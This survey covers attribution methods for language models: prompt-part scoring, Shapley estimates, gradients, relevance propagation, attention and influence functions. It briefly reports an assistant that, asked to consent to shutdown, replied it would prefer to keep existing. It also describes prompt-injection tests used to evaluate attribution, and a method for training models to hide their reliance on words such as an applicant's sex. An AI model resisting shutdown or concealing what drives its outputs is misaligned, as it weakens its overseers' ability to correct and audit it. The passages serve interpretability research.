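Exact Shapley values require running the model on every combination of parts. With 20 parts, that means $2^{20}$ runs, which would take about 12 days at one per second. Faster methods skip most of the combinations by making assumptions about the model's behaviour.

The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to score sentences instead of words. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this and also assumes that each statement in an answer depends on only a few sentences. It deletes each sentence with probability one half, computes the probability $p$ of the original statement, and repeats this with new random deletions. It then fits a linear model with a penalty like LIME's, but weights all the altered copies equally and predicts $\log(p/(1-p))$, which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit. If the statement depends on $k$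 of $d$ sentences, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log d$. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). They measured how far the statement's probability fell when they removed the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores ranked random deletions by their effect. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity for Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. It also did well in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B. It was better than Kernel SHAP at finding influential sentences, especially with few runs. It was less accurate when the parts were single words, probably because words depend on each other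 more than sentences do.

A linear model leaves out interactions between parts, which matter more in some cases than in others. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) tested all 8,192 combinations of a set of instructions and worked examples placed before the question "3+2=". The separate effects of these components explained 72 per cent of the variation in the correct answer's score for Mistral-7B and 77 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. Wrong examples hurt both models' performance, while correct ones did not always help.

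In language, interactions can reverse the meaning. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the praise comes from the pair. SPEX writes the model's output as a sum over sets of parts $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|T \cap S|} F(T)$$

Each set adds its coefficient $F(T)$ when an even number of its members are present and subtracts it when the number is odd. For the contract, the coefficients are 0.425 for the empty set, −0.125 for A, −0.125 for B and −0.075 for the pair. The other four sets all include C and have coefficients of zero. The four nonzero coefficients reproduce every row of the table exactly, including the overlap that LIME's fit missed.

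A prompt with 1,000 parts has $2^{1000}$ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that nearly all are close to zero. It chooses which parts to mask in each run using an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. A decoding algorithm then works out from the outputs which sets of parts matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) supports the assumption that few coefficients matter, finding that the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions nearly reproduced a model's output on every masked version of the input.

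Kang and colleagues define faithfulness as $R^2$, the share of variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts when random parts of the prompt are masked. SPEX improved on single-part scores by up to 20 per cent on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on HotpotQA and DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs, with Llama-3.2-3B. SHAP's $R^2$ was below zero, which is worse than predicting the average output every time. The contract example shows a likely reason. Shapley values must be exact for the empty and full prompts, so they predict 0.35 with only A or only B, where the true figure is 0.5. Their $R^2$ is 0.69, compared with 0.85 for the equal-weight regression. In a long prompt, nearly all random masks remove about half of the parts, which is as far as possible from both the empty and the full prompt.

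This also means a high $R^2$ for words mostly reflects how well the explanation predicts the model's behavior on garbled text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent wording. It reports more stable and plausible explanations, but these aren't necessarily more faithful.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for a prompt with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses the fact that when a set of parts matters, the smaller sets inside it usually matter too. More than 80 per cent of the sets one member smaller than a strong interaction were also among the strongest interactions. ProxySPEX fits a sum of small decision trees, which learn such patterns well, to the masked runs and reads the coefficients off the trees. Its $R^2$ was 15 to 25 per cent better than that of sparse linear regression on average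 across four datasets, including HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B and DROP with Llama-3-8B. The trees do much worse when interactions lack this nested pattern.

| Method | Runs for a prompt with 100 parts |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | About $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| SPEX | About 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 |
| Leave-one-out | 101 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 |

The explanations also become harder to read as they become more accurate. ProxySPEX needs about 200 coefficients for a good fit, and few users will want to study 200 overlapping groups of words. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises a related doubt about the finding that SPEX's interactions agree with human-marked evidence in HotpotQA. The annotators marked pieces of text but not the interactions between them, so their marks cannot confirm that people understand the interactions.

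Another way to save money is to do most of the runs on a cheaper model. Replacing the expensive model entirely is risky because models differ in what they rely on. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), the sentence scores of one open model accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in another's scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the cheaper model only to narrow the search. The cheaper model scores the paragraphs of a long document, keeps the highest-scoring ones, scores the sentences in those, and continues until a small region remains. LIME then runs on the expensive model, removing words from that region and leaving the rest of the document in place.

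Liu and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts from the CUAD dataset. They deleted between 1 and 100 of the top-ranked words and averaged the fall in the probability of the answer. For GPT-4o, the average fall was 0.481 with Focus-LIME, compared with 0 for both ordinary LIME with 1,000 samples and explanations taken entirely from the cheap model. With Focus-LIME, the average fall was 0.524 for DeepSeek V3 on the contracts and 0.287 for both models on scientific papers.

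A score of zero is easy to beat, however. A contract can run to 6,000 words, and 1,000 samples are far too few to score each word separately. A sentence-level method such as ContextCite would have been a stronger baseline. Focus-LIME can also bring back the redundancy problem. If Illinois law appears in two clauses and the cheap model keeps only one for scoring, the other stays in every prompt and continues to support the answer.

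### Scoring a free-text answer

All these methods need a numerical score for every run, which is easy to produce when the answer is "Illinois" but harder when it is a paragraph. ContextCite and SPEX keep the original answer fixed and compute its probability after each removal, using the product of its token probabilities or a length-adjusted version. The model generates no new text, so there is no sampling noise. But the user needs an interface that returns probabilities for a supplied answer, and the score depends on wording as well as meaning. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A removal that made the model switch from one to the other would look important, although the advice is the same.

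The alternative is to generate a new answer after each removal and compare it with the original. A common method converts both texts into vectors and measures the angle between them, but a statement and its negation can have similar vectors. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead uses a separate model to judge whether the new text entails the original sentence, which counts contradictions as changes but not paraphrases.

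One new answer is still not enough because of sampling noise. Rauba and colleagues sample many answers to the original prompt and many more after replacing one word with a close neighbour. They then test whether answers differ more between the two groups than within them, which gives each word an effect size and a p-value. In one example, a model's legal advice changed with the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. The method requires a full set of samples for every replacement.

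### Which Shapley guarantees survive sampling

Shapley's proof assumes that the same combination of parts always produces the same output. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine what happens when the output varies. The table shows their results and the approximate number of runs for ten parts.

| Method | Runs | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new run every time | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
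| Shapley, each output stored and reused | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley within a sliding window of three parts | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails because the formula uses each combination more than once. It adds the output with only A present when computing A's score and subtracts it when computing B's, so the two uses should cancel when the scores are summed. If one run gives 0.52 and the next gives 0.47, they don't cancel, and the scores no longer add up to the total. Averaging several runs reduces the discrepancy but may not eliminate it.

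The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player hold only for the recorded outputs. A sentence scores zero if adding it never changes the recorded output. With random sampling, that output will often change even when the sentence is irrelevant, so C would usually get a small score. Storing outputs does not solve this, because the runs with and without C are still separate random draws. It guarantees that the scores fairly divide one set of draws, and Naudot and colleagues warn that storing them can make the model look less random than it is.

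In the example task, GPT-4.1 mini diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Among the methods that need less computation than the full Shapley calculation, using stored outputs gave scores that stayed most consistently close to the full calculation, while the agreement of leave-one-out fluctuated. This comparison tests how well the shortcuts approximate Shapley values, not whether any of the scores are faithful. Longer prompts force the user to sample combinations of parts, which adds further error.

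### Dependence on the prompt and the process behind the answer

The best evidence that removal scores can find real causes comes from cases where the cause is known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on documents containing hidden instructions that hijack a model's answer. Of 91 attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90 per cent of a small set of handwritten attacks. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire above the planted text. This was arguably correct, because the model also refused without the attack.

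A high score therefore shows fairly clearly that the output depended on that part in the versions tested. A low score is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the sentence, or another sentence may have contained the same information. The model may also have learned the fact in training, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that it can then give the same answer with the evidence removed. The paper also warns that unnatural text can trigger refusals, which would give a harmless word a high score.

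A generated sentence can also depend on the prompt indirectly, through the model's own earlier words. Suppose an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite holds the first sentence fixed when it scores the second, so the age may not seem to depend on the document at all. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing attributions back through each generated step to the prompt. Adding this to five existing attribution methods improved the results in all 40 deletion tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B.

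Even perfect scores would not show how a model reaches its answer. Two models that give identical outputs for every combination of parts must get identical scores, even if one does arithmetic and the other looks up a memorised answer. This limit affects Kang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o mini on a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. Using SPEX, they found that both uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the classic puzzle. This is plausible, but the same interaction could appear if the model had failed to use the word "away". Telling these explanations apart would require testing new prompts or examining the model's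 internals.

Butler and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that ProxySPEX addresses "what combinations of inputs matter?" and leave how the model computes with those inputs to research on its internal mechanisms. They also took a step toward studying those mechanisms by switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, instead of masking words, while the model answered multiple-choice history questions. Removing the heads selected with ProxySPEX reduced accuracy less than removing those selected with a linear method, and interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the deeper layers. This identifies groups of heads that accuracy depends on, but not what those heads compute.

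## Scoring parts of the prompt with gradients, relevance propagation and attention

Anyone with access to a model's weights can score every token in a prompt using gradients, relevance propagation or attention weights. These methods need only one or a few runs of the model, so they take much less computation than removing words, which can require hundreds of runs. But they are less direct, because they don't measure how the output changes when a word is removed.

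### Gradients and saturation

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so gradient methods use the numbers in the vector that represents each token. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, finds how fast the answer's logit would rise or fall as each number increases. The input × gradient method multiplies each number by its rate and adds the products to get one score per token. The score estimates how much the logit would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the rates stayed constant.

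Gradients often don't show how much each input contributed to the output. Suppose two pieces of evidence, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each suffice for an answer, so that the output is $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. When both are fully present, at (1, 1), their sum is 2, but the output is capped at 1. A small change to either input then has no effect, so both gradients are zero even though the two inputs produced the whole output, a problem called saturation. Leave-one-out also gives both inputs zero, since either one alone keeps the output at 1.

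Integrated gradients avoids the problem by starting from a baseline input $x'$, moving gradually to the real input $x$, and averaging the gradient along the way:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gradient is 1 until the halfway point, where the sum of the inputs reaches the limit, and 0 after that. The average is 0.5, so each input scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness and is the same as the efficiency property of Shapley values.

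The scores depend on the baseline, however. Starting from (0.5, 0) gives the inputs scores of 1/6 and 1/3, so the second looks twice as important. Starting from (1, 0) gives both a score of zero. Text has no obvious neutral baseline. Researchers may use a vector of zeros or the vector of an end-of-text marker, but the points between either one and a real word's vector generally don't correspond to any word. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, compared two baselines on tabular and image data and found that the choice mattered. They saw no way to know the right one in advance without strong knowledge of the data and model.

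### Relevance propagation

Gradients also become noisy in deep networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) tries to avoid this by dividing up the output one layer at a time. It starts with the answer's logit and passes it backwards, giving each neuron a share called its relevance. If neuron $j$ received $z_{ij}$ from neuron $i$, then $i$ gets back

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

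A neuron with a relevance of 8 that received 3 from one input and 1 from another therefore passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same at every layer back to the tokens.

This rule suits layers that add up weighted inputs, but attention in a transformer also multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the prompt. An earlier version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. It assigns relevance to the text that an attention head copied from, but not to the text that caused the head to attend to it. Early implementations also skipped the feed-forward networks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

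Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the missing operations. When the model multiplies two numbers, each gets half the relevance. For the softmax that produces attention weights, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation with a constant term. The constant absorbs some relevance, because a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the layers that rescale activations, where a linear approximation at the actual input would lose about 99 per cent of it.

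Scoring a prompt this way takes about as much computation as one backward pass, or two forward passes and one backward pass with a common memory-saving technique. Leave-one-out takes 1,001 forward passes for a 1,000-token prompt, though it uses less memory.

To test faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in Llama 2 7B's input, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse. The score is the gap between the two model-confidence curves, so higher is better and random rankings score about zero. Attention rollout, one of the methods in the table, multiplies attention weights across layers to trace information back to the prompt.

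| Method | Classifying film reviews | Predicting the next word of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

For questions that Mixtral 8x7B answered correctly, the token that AttnLRP scored highest fell within the marked answer in the passage 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for CP-LRP. This test mainly measures plausibility, since the model may also have relied on other text.

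AttnLRP also scores internal neurons, because relevance passes through every layer. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and AttnLRP gave a high score to a neuron that responds to text about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off that neuron and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model wrote that the bears lived in "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The neurons clearly can affect the output, but changing both at once doesn't show how much the cold neuron contributed to "Arctic".

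LRP's scores can also depend on details of the arithmetic that don't affect the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, splitting relevance equally at each step gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. This difference doesn't help someone who wants to know which words mattered, though one could defend it by arguing that the two networks do compute differently.

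You et al. also compared the methods with leave-one-out on BERT, an early transformer from Google. On short film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.52 for CP-LRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. Leave-one-out misses redundant evidence, which weakens the case against AttnLRP. On longer reviews, leave-one-out scored only 3.14 on a test much like the one in the table, against 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP's lead there reverses the Llama 2 result, so neither version of LRP is clearly better across models.

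Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers ignore positional encoding, the information about each token's position, and so fail to conserve total relevance.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are appealing as explanations because the model already computes them and they seem to show which words it used. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared them with other importance scores in BiLSTMs, older networks that read text in both directions and then use a single attention layer. On long film reviews, the rank correlation of attention was only 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.3 with leave-one-out scores. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before attention. It was probably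 lower in the BiLSTM because that network combines information from neighbouring words before attention, so a high weight at one word's position can reflect other words.

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained models. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but other weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. They concluded that it was misleading to present "waste" as the reason for the prediction.

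Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but disputed Jain and Wallace's second argument, that attention doesn't explain a prediction if very different weights give nearly the same one. Jain and Wallace had shuffled the weights or searched automatically for new ones separately for each text, instead of training a model that produced them. A prediction can also have more than one valid explanation. On two news datasets, giving every word equal attention reduced the F1 score by less than 0.01, so these tasks could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

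Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace's search had found. They then fed each set of weights into a simple network that saw words without their context. On long film reviews, this network's F1 score was 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the original weights did contain information about which words were useful. But the alternative weights did just as well as the originals at distinguishing two kinds of anaemia in medical records.

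Attention weights faithfully describe one step of a model's computation, but the words with the largest weights did not necessarily cause the answer. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the weights and found that larger ones tended to matter more, but that gradients often predicted a weight's effect better than its size did. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a way to train models that put little attention on chosen words while still relying on them. A developer could use this method to hide a model's dependence on an applicant's sex, for example.

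That debate mostly concerned networks with one attention layer, whereas a large transformer has many heads in each of dozens of layers. A large attention weight may apply to a value vector that hardly affects the answer, and after the first layer each position contains information from other words. In the tests on Llama 2, attention rollout did worse than random, but weighting it by gradients made it one of the best methods. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, reports that rollout favoured punctuation and structural markers in a small sentiment model, based only on inspecting examples. The evidence is good enough to rule out raw attention as a stand-alone measure of importance, but not its use as part of a better measure.

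### What attribution scores cannot tell a user

Even exact scores can be useless for some questions. Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A linear method scores each feature on its own whenever the model adds up separate effects of the features. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if a class of models is rich enough, as neural networks generally are, no rule for reading such scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near a given input.

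When a model has only one input, completeness forces that input's score to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Take $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the input scores 1 in both. But increasing the input slightly raises $f$ and lowers $g$. A loan applicant who saw only the score could not tell whether to raise or lower the input.

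This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular and three image datasets to test whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the experiments used language models.

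The theorem doesn't rule out every approach. Plain gradients reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes, and most methods work on linear models. A user can also test the behaviour directly. With ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a specified sensitivity over 90 per cent of the time without false alarms. Questions about a prompt often need fewer runs. To find out whether a different job title would change the answer, the user can change the title and run the model again. Under the theorem, Shapley values also still measure what they are defined to measure.

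*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for correlated features. Equally good models can rank these features in opposite orders, so no single ranking can cover all the features, be faithful and stay stable. This matters more when retraining or switching models than when explaining one answer from a fixed model.

### Comparing gradients with deletion on language models

Shilpika and colleagues compared the two approaches on six language models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They tested input × gradient, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, LIME, removal of one token at a time, and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. They added a score of their own:

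$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with token } i \text{ unknown})}$$

The denominator averages over every vocabulary token that could fill that position, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. A negative score means the response would have been more likely, on average, with the token unknown. In a question about the Cassini space probe, part of the label "Passage" had a negative score for a small Llama model. Changing the label to "Sentence" turned a muddled response into a clear one.

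On four faithfulness measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the new score was usually better than the others or close to them. But the comparison used only seven prompts, which is far too few to rank the methods. The deletion test also replaced tokens instead of removing them, which may favour a score based on replacements. The new score takes a lot of computation because it tries the whole vocabulary at every position.

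### Tracing an answer through its reasoning

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* traces an answer back through the model's earlier sentences with a method called CAGE. CAGE builds a graph whose nodes are pieces of text, usually sentences, whereas other attribution graphs link features inside the model. For each generated sentence, CAGE uses an existing method to score all the earlier text, both prompt and reasoning. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

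Take the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." again. The first sentence might draw 0.9 of its influence from the document in the prompt and 0.1 from the question. The second might draw 0.8 from the first and 0.2 from the question. CAGE multiplies along the path, so the document gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the question gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If the matrix $A$ holds all the direct shares, the total influence along every path is

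$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

One test gave arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences to four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It measured coverage, the fraction of the original sentences whose share of the attribution was within 50 per cent of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average and 134 per cent at most. Most of the improvement came with methods that remove or replace text. With integrated gradients, coverage rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on one model but hardly changed or fell slightly on two others.

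Coverage is a questionable measure of faithfulness because it assumes that the model used every original sentence about equally. The irrelevant sentences were also easy to spot, since each one read "Unrelated sentence." Deletion tests are better evidence. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic problems, lowering the area under the deletion curve by 16 per cent on average. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the average improvement was 11 per cent on two other datasets, one of multi-step questions and one of tasks that involved repeating facts from the prompt.

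However, the rescaling makes CAGE drop any evidence that counted against a sentence and always trace all of an answer's influence back to the prompt. If a model recalled the man's age from its training data, the graph would still divide all the credit among the sentences in the prompt.

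## Tracing an answer to training examples

Training data attribution looks for the source of an answer by scoring how much each training example contributed to it. Scoring the prompt cannot reveal this source when the model is recalling a fact from its training. Explanation by example shows the user training examples that make the answer easier to understand, whether or not those examples caused it.

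### Teaching with examples

In DARPA's programme, the Rutgers team explained by example with a method called Bayesian teaching. The idea is to choose a few training examples from which a learner would infer what the AI concluded. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) give the probability of choosing a set of examples $D$ to teach a conclusion $\Theta$ as

$$P_T(D \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid D)\,P_T(D)}{\sum_{D'} P_L(\Theta \mid D')\,P_T(D')}$$

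$P_L(\Theta \mid D)$ is the probability that the learner reaches the conclusion after seeing the examples, and $P_T(D)$ is a prior that favors some kinds of sets, such as small ones.

The study sought to explain a network's answer about whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung. A program chose from 10,000 random sets of four training images, each containing a correct positive, a correct negative, a false positive and a false negative. It used a simplified learner, which was a copy of the network with its final decision rule refitted to only the four images in a set. The program picked a set that made this copy assign a very high probability to the network's answer. The chosen images therefore show what would lead the simplified learner to that answer, but the network might well have reached it without them.

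Seven radiology residents and a medical student each saw eight X-rays, half of which the network had misdiagnosed. On average they correctly predicted the network's diagnosis for six, consistent with Turek's summary that radiologists predicted the algorithm's output better than the condition. But they had also seen a map of where the network detected signs of a collapsed lung in that X-ray, which nearly reveals the diagnosis, and no one made predictions without explanations for comparison. In a second task, participants decided whether to certify the network for similar cases. They certified it for 46 of 64 correct diagnoses and 25 of 64 wrong ones, but showing examples as well as the map made no reliable difference. The study is therefore weak evidence that the examples helped.

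### The influence function

To tell whether a training example contributed to an answer, we need to know what the model would have answered without it. Retraining a large model once per example is infeasible, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing an example. Koh and Liang adapted this technique from 1970s statistics to neural networks in 2017.

Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples, where the loss $L$ is high if the model gives the actual text a low probability. Suppose one example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters shift slightly, and so does any output $f$, such as the log-probability of an answer. The influence of $z$ is the rate of that change:

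$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = \left.\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The last term, $\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$, is the gradient of the loss on $z$. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, or curvature matrix, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the push where the loss curves sharply, because moving the parameters in those directions would quickly raise the average loss. Where the loss is nearly flat, the parameters move a long way. $\nabla f(\theta^*)$ converts the parameter change into a change in the answer. Removing an example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

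A simple example is a model with one parameter, whose loss on each training number is half the squared distance between the parameter and that number. If the numbers are 2, 4 and 9, the best parameter is their mean, 5. The curvature is 1 and the influence of the 9 on the parameter is 4, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower the parameter to 5 − 4/3 ≈ 3.67. The new mean is actually 3. The formula underestimates the drop because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the 9's weight, but with a million numbers the error would be negligible.

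A more serious difficulty with neural networks is that the formula assumes training reached a unique minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, and many settings of the parameters may fit the data equally well, so $H$ may have no inverse. Researchers usually replace it with a related matrix that always has one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that the score then estimates what would happen if the finished model trained a little more on $z$, under a penalty for moving far from its current parameters and outputs. That can differ from what would happen if the developer retrained the model from scratch without $z$.

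The matrix is also too large to store, let alone invert, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, which would take up some ten billion terabytes.

### Avoiding the curvature matrix

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers, leaving one block of the matrix per layer. It then approximates each block by combining two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 40,000 outputs has 400 million weights, so its full block has $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ entries, while the two small matrices have 1.7 billion between them. Inverting the small matrices gives the inverse of their combination. A final step re-estimates the curvature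 along each direction defined by the small matrices.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) shrinks the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which can reduce millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are to each other. With 4,000 numbers per gradient, the matrix to invert has only 16 million entries. TRAK also averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to reduce the effect of randomness in training. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that shrinking the gradients too much may leave TRAK unable to distinguish influential examples from unrelated ones.

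Both methods still need a gradient for every training example they score. Computing these for a whole pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues estimated at millions of dollars for the models of the time. They tried two shortcuts. One scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and answer, so it could miss any influence that didn't depend on shared wording. The other compressed the gradients of many answers and compared them with each training gradient in a single pass over at least 10 million sequences, which was only a fraction of the corpus.

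### What influence scores suggested about large models

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one example, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replied that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the top-ranked training sequences shared words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning, such as one about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top-ranked sequences included a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer talks to a crew who must leave it behind, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Grosse and colleagues took such patterns as evidence that role-playing came from imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

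The scores also depended on word order. A training text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a text that named George Washington before his office would have very little influence.

A list of top sequences gives only part of the explanation. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. Grosse and colleagues also left out sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether such sequences were errors or real influences, so leaving them out makes the lists more plausible but may not make them more faithful.

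"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked EK-FAC's influence estimates on an 810-million-parameter model against the effect of penalised extra training, and EK-FAC did about as well as a much slower method. The paper did not compare the estimates with actual retraining, which would have taken too much compute.

### Comparing predictions with retraining

The usual retraining test is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues defined. A researcher trains new models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output for the same prompt. The researcher then predicts each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that model's subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The test typically takes 100 or more training runs, so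 researchers use it on small models or on fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random 1 per cent portions of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Existing methods predicted the effects no better than guessing, whereas MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.97. MAGIC treats the whole training run as one long calculation and works backwards from the answer, through every training step, to the weight of each example, without needing a curvature matrix. They fixed the order of the data and all other randomness so that they were predicting changes to one specific model, which is harder for the older methods because those predict the average over many possible runs.

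MAGIC is accurate, but each answer needs its own backward pass through training, which takes an amount of computation comparable to training itself. It also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard procedures need modification first. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by measuring weighted combinations of many answers in one pass and estimating the individual influences from a few such passes. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

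Another test is to remove the top-ranked examples and check whether the model still gives the answer. Park and colleagues did this for a 300-million-parameter model fine-tuned on short texts labelled with the facts they stated. They compared TRAK with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. BM25 was much better at finding texts that stated the fact. But removing the texts TRAK ranked highest cut accuracy by 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for BM25's top-ranked texts and 12 per cent for all the texts labelled as stating the facts.

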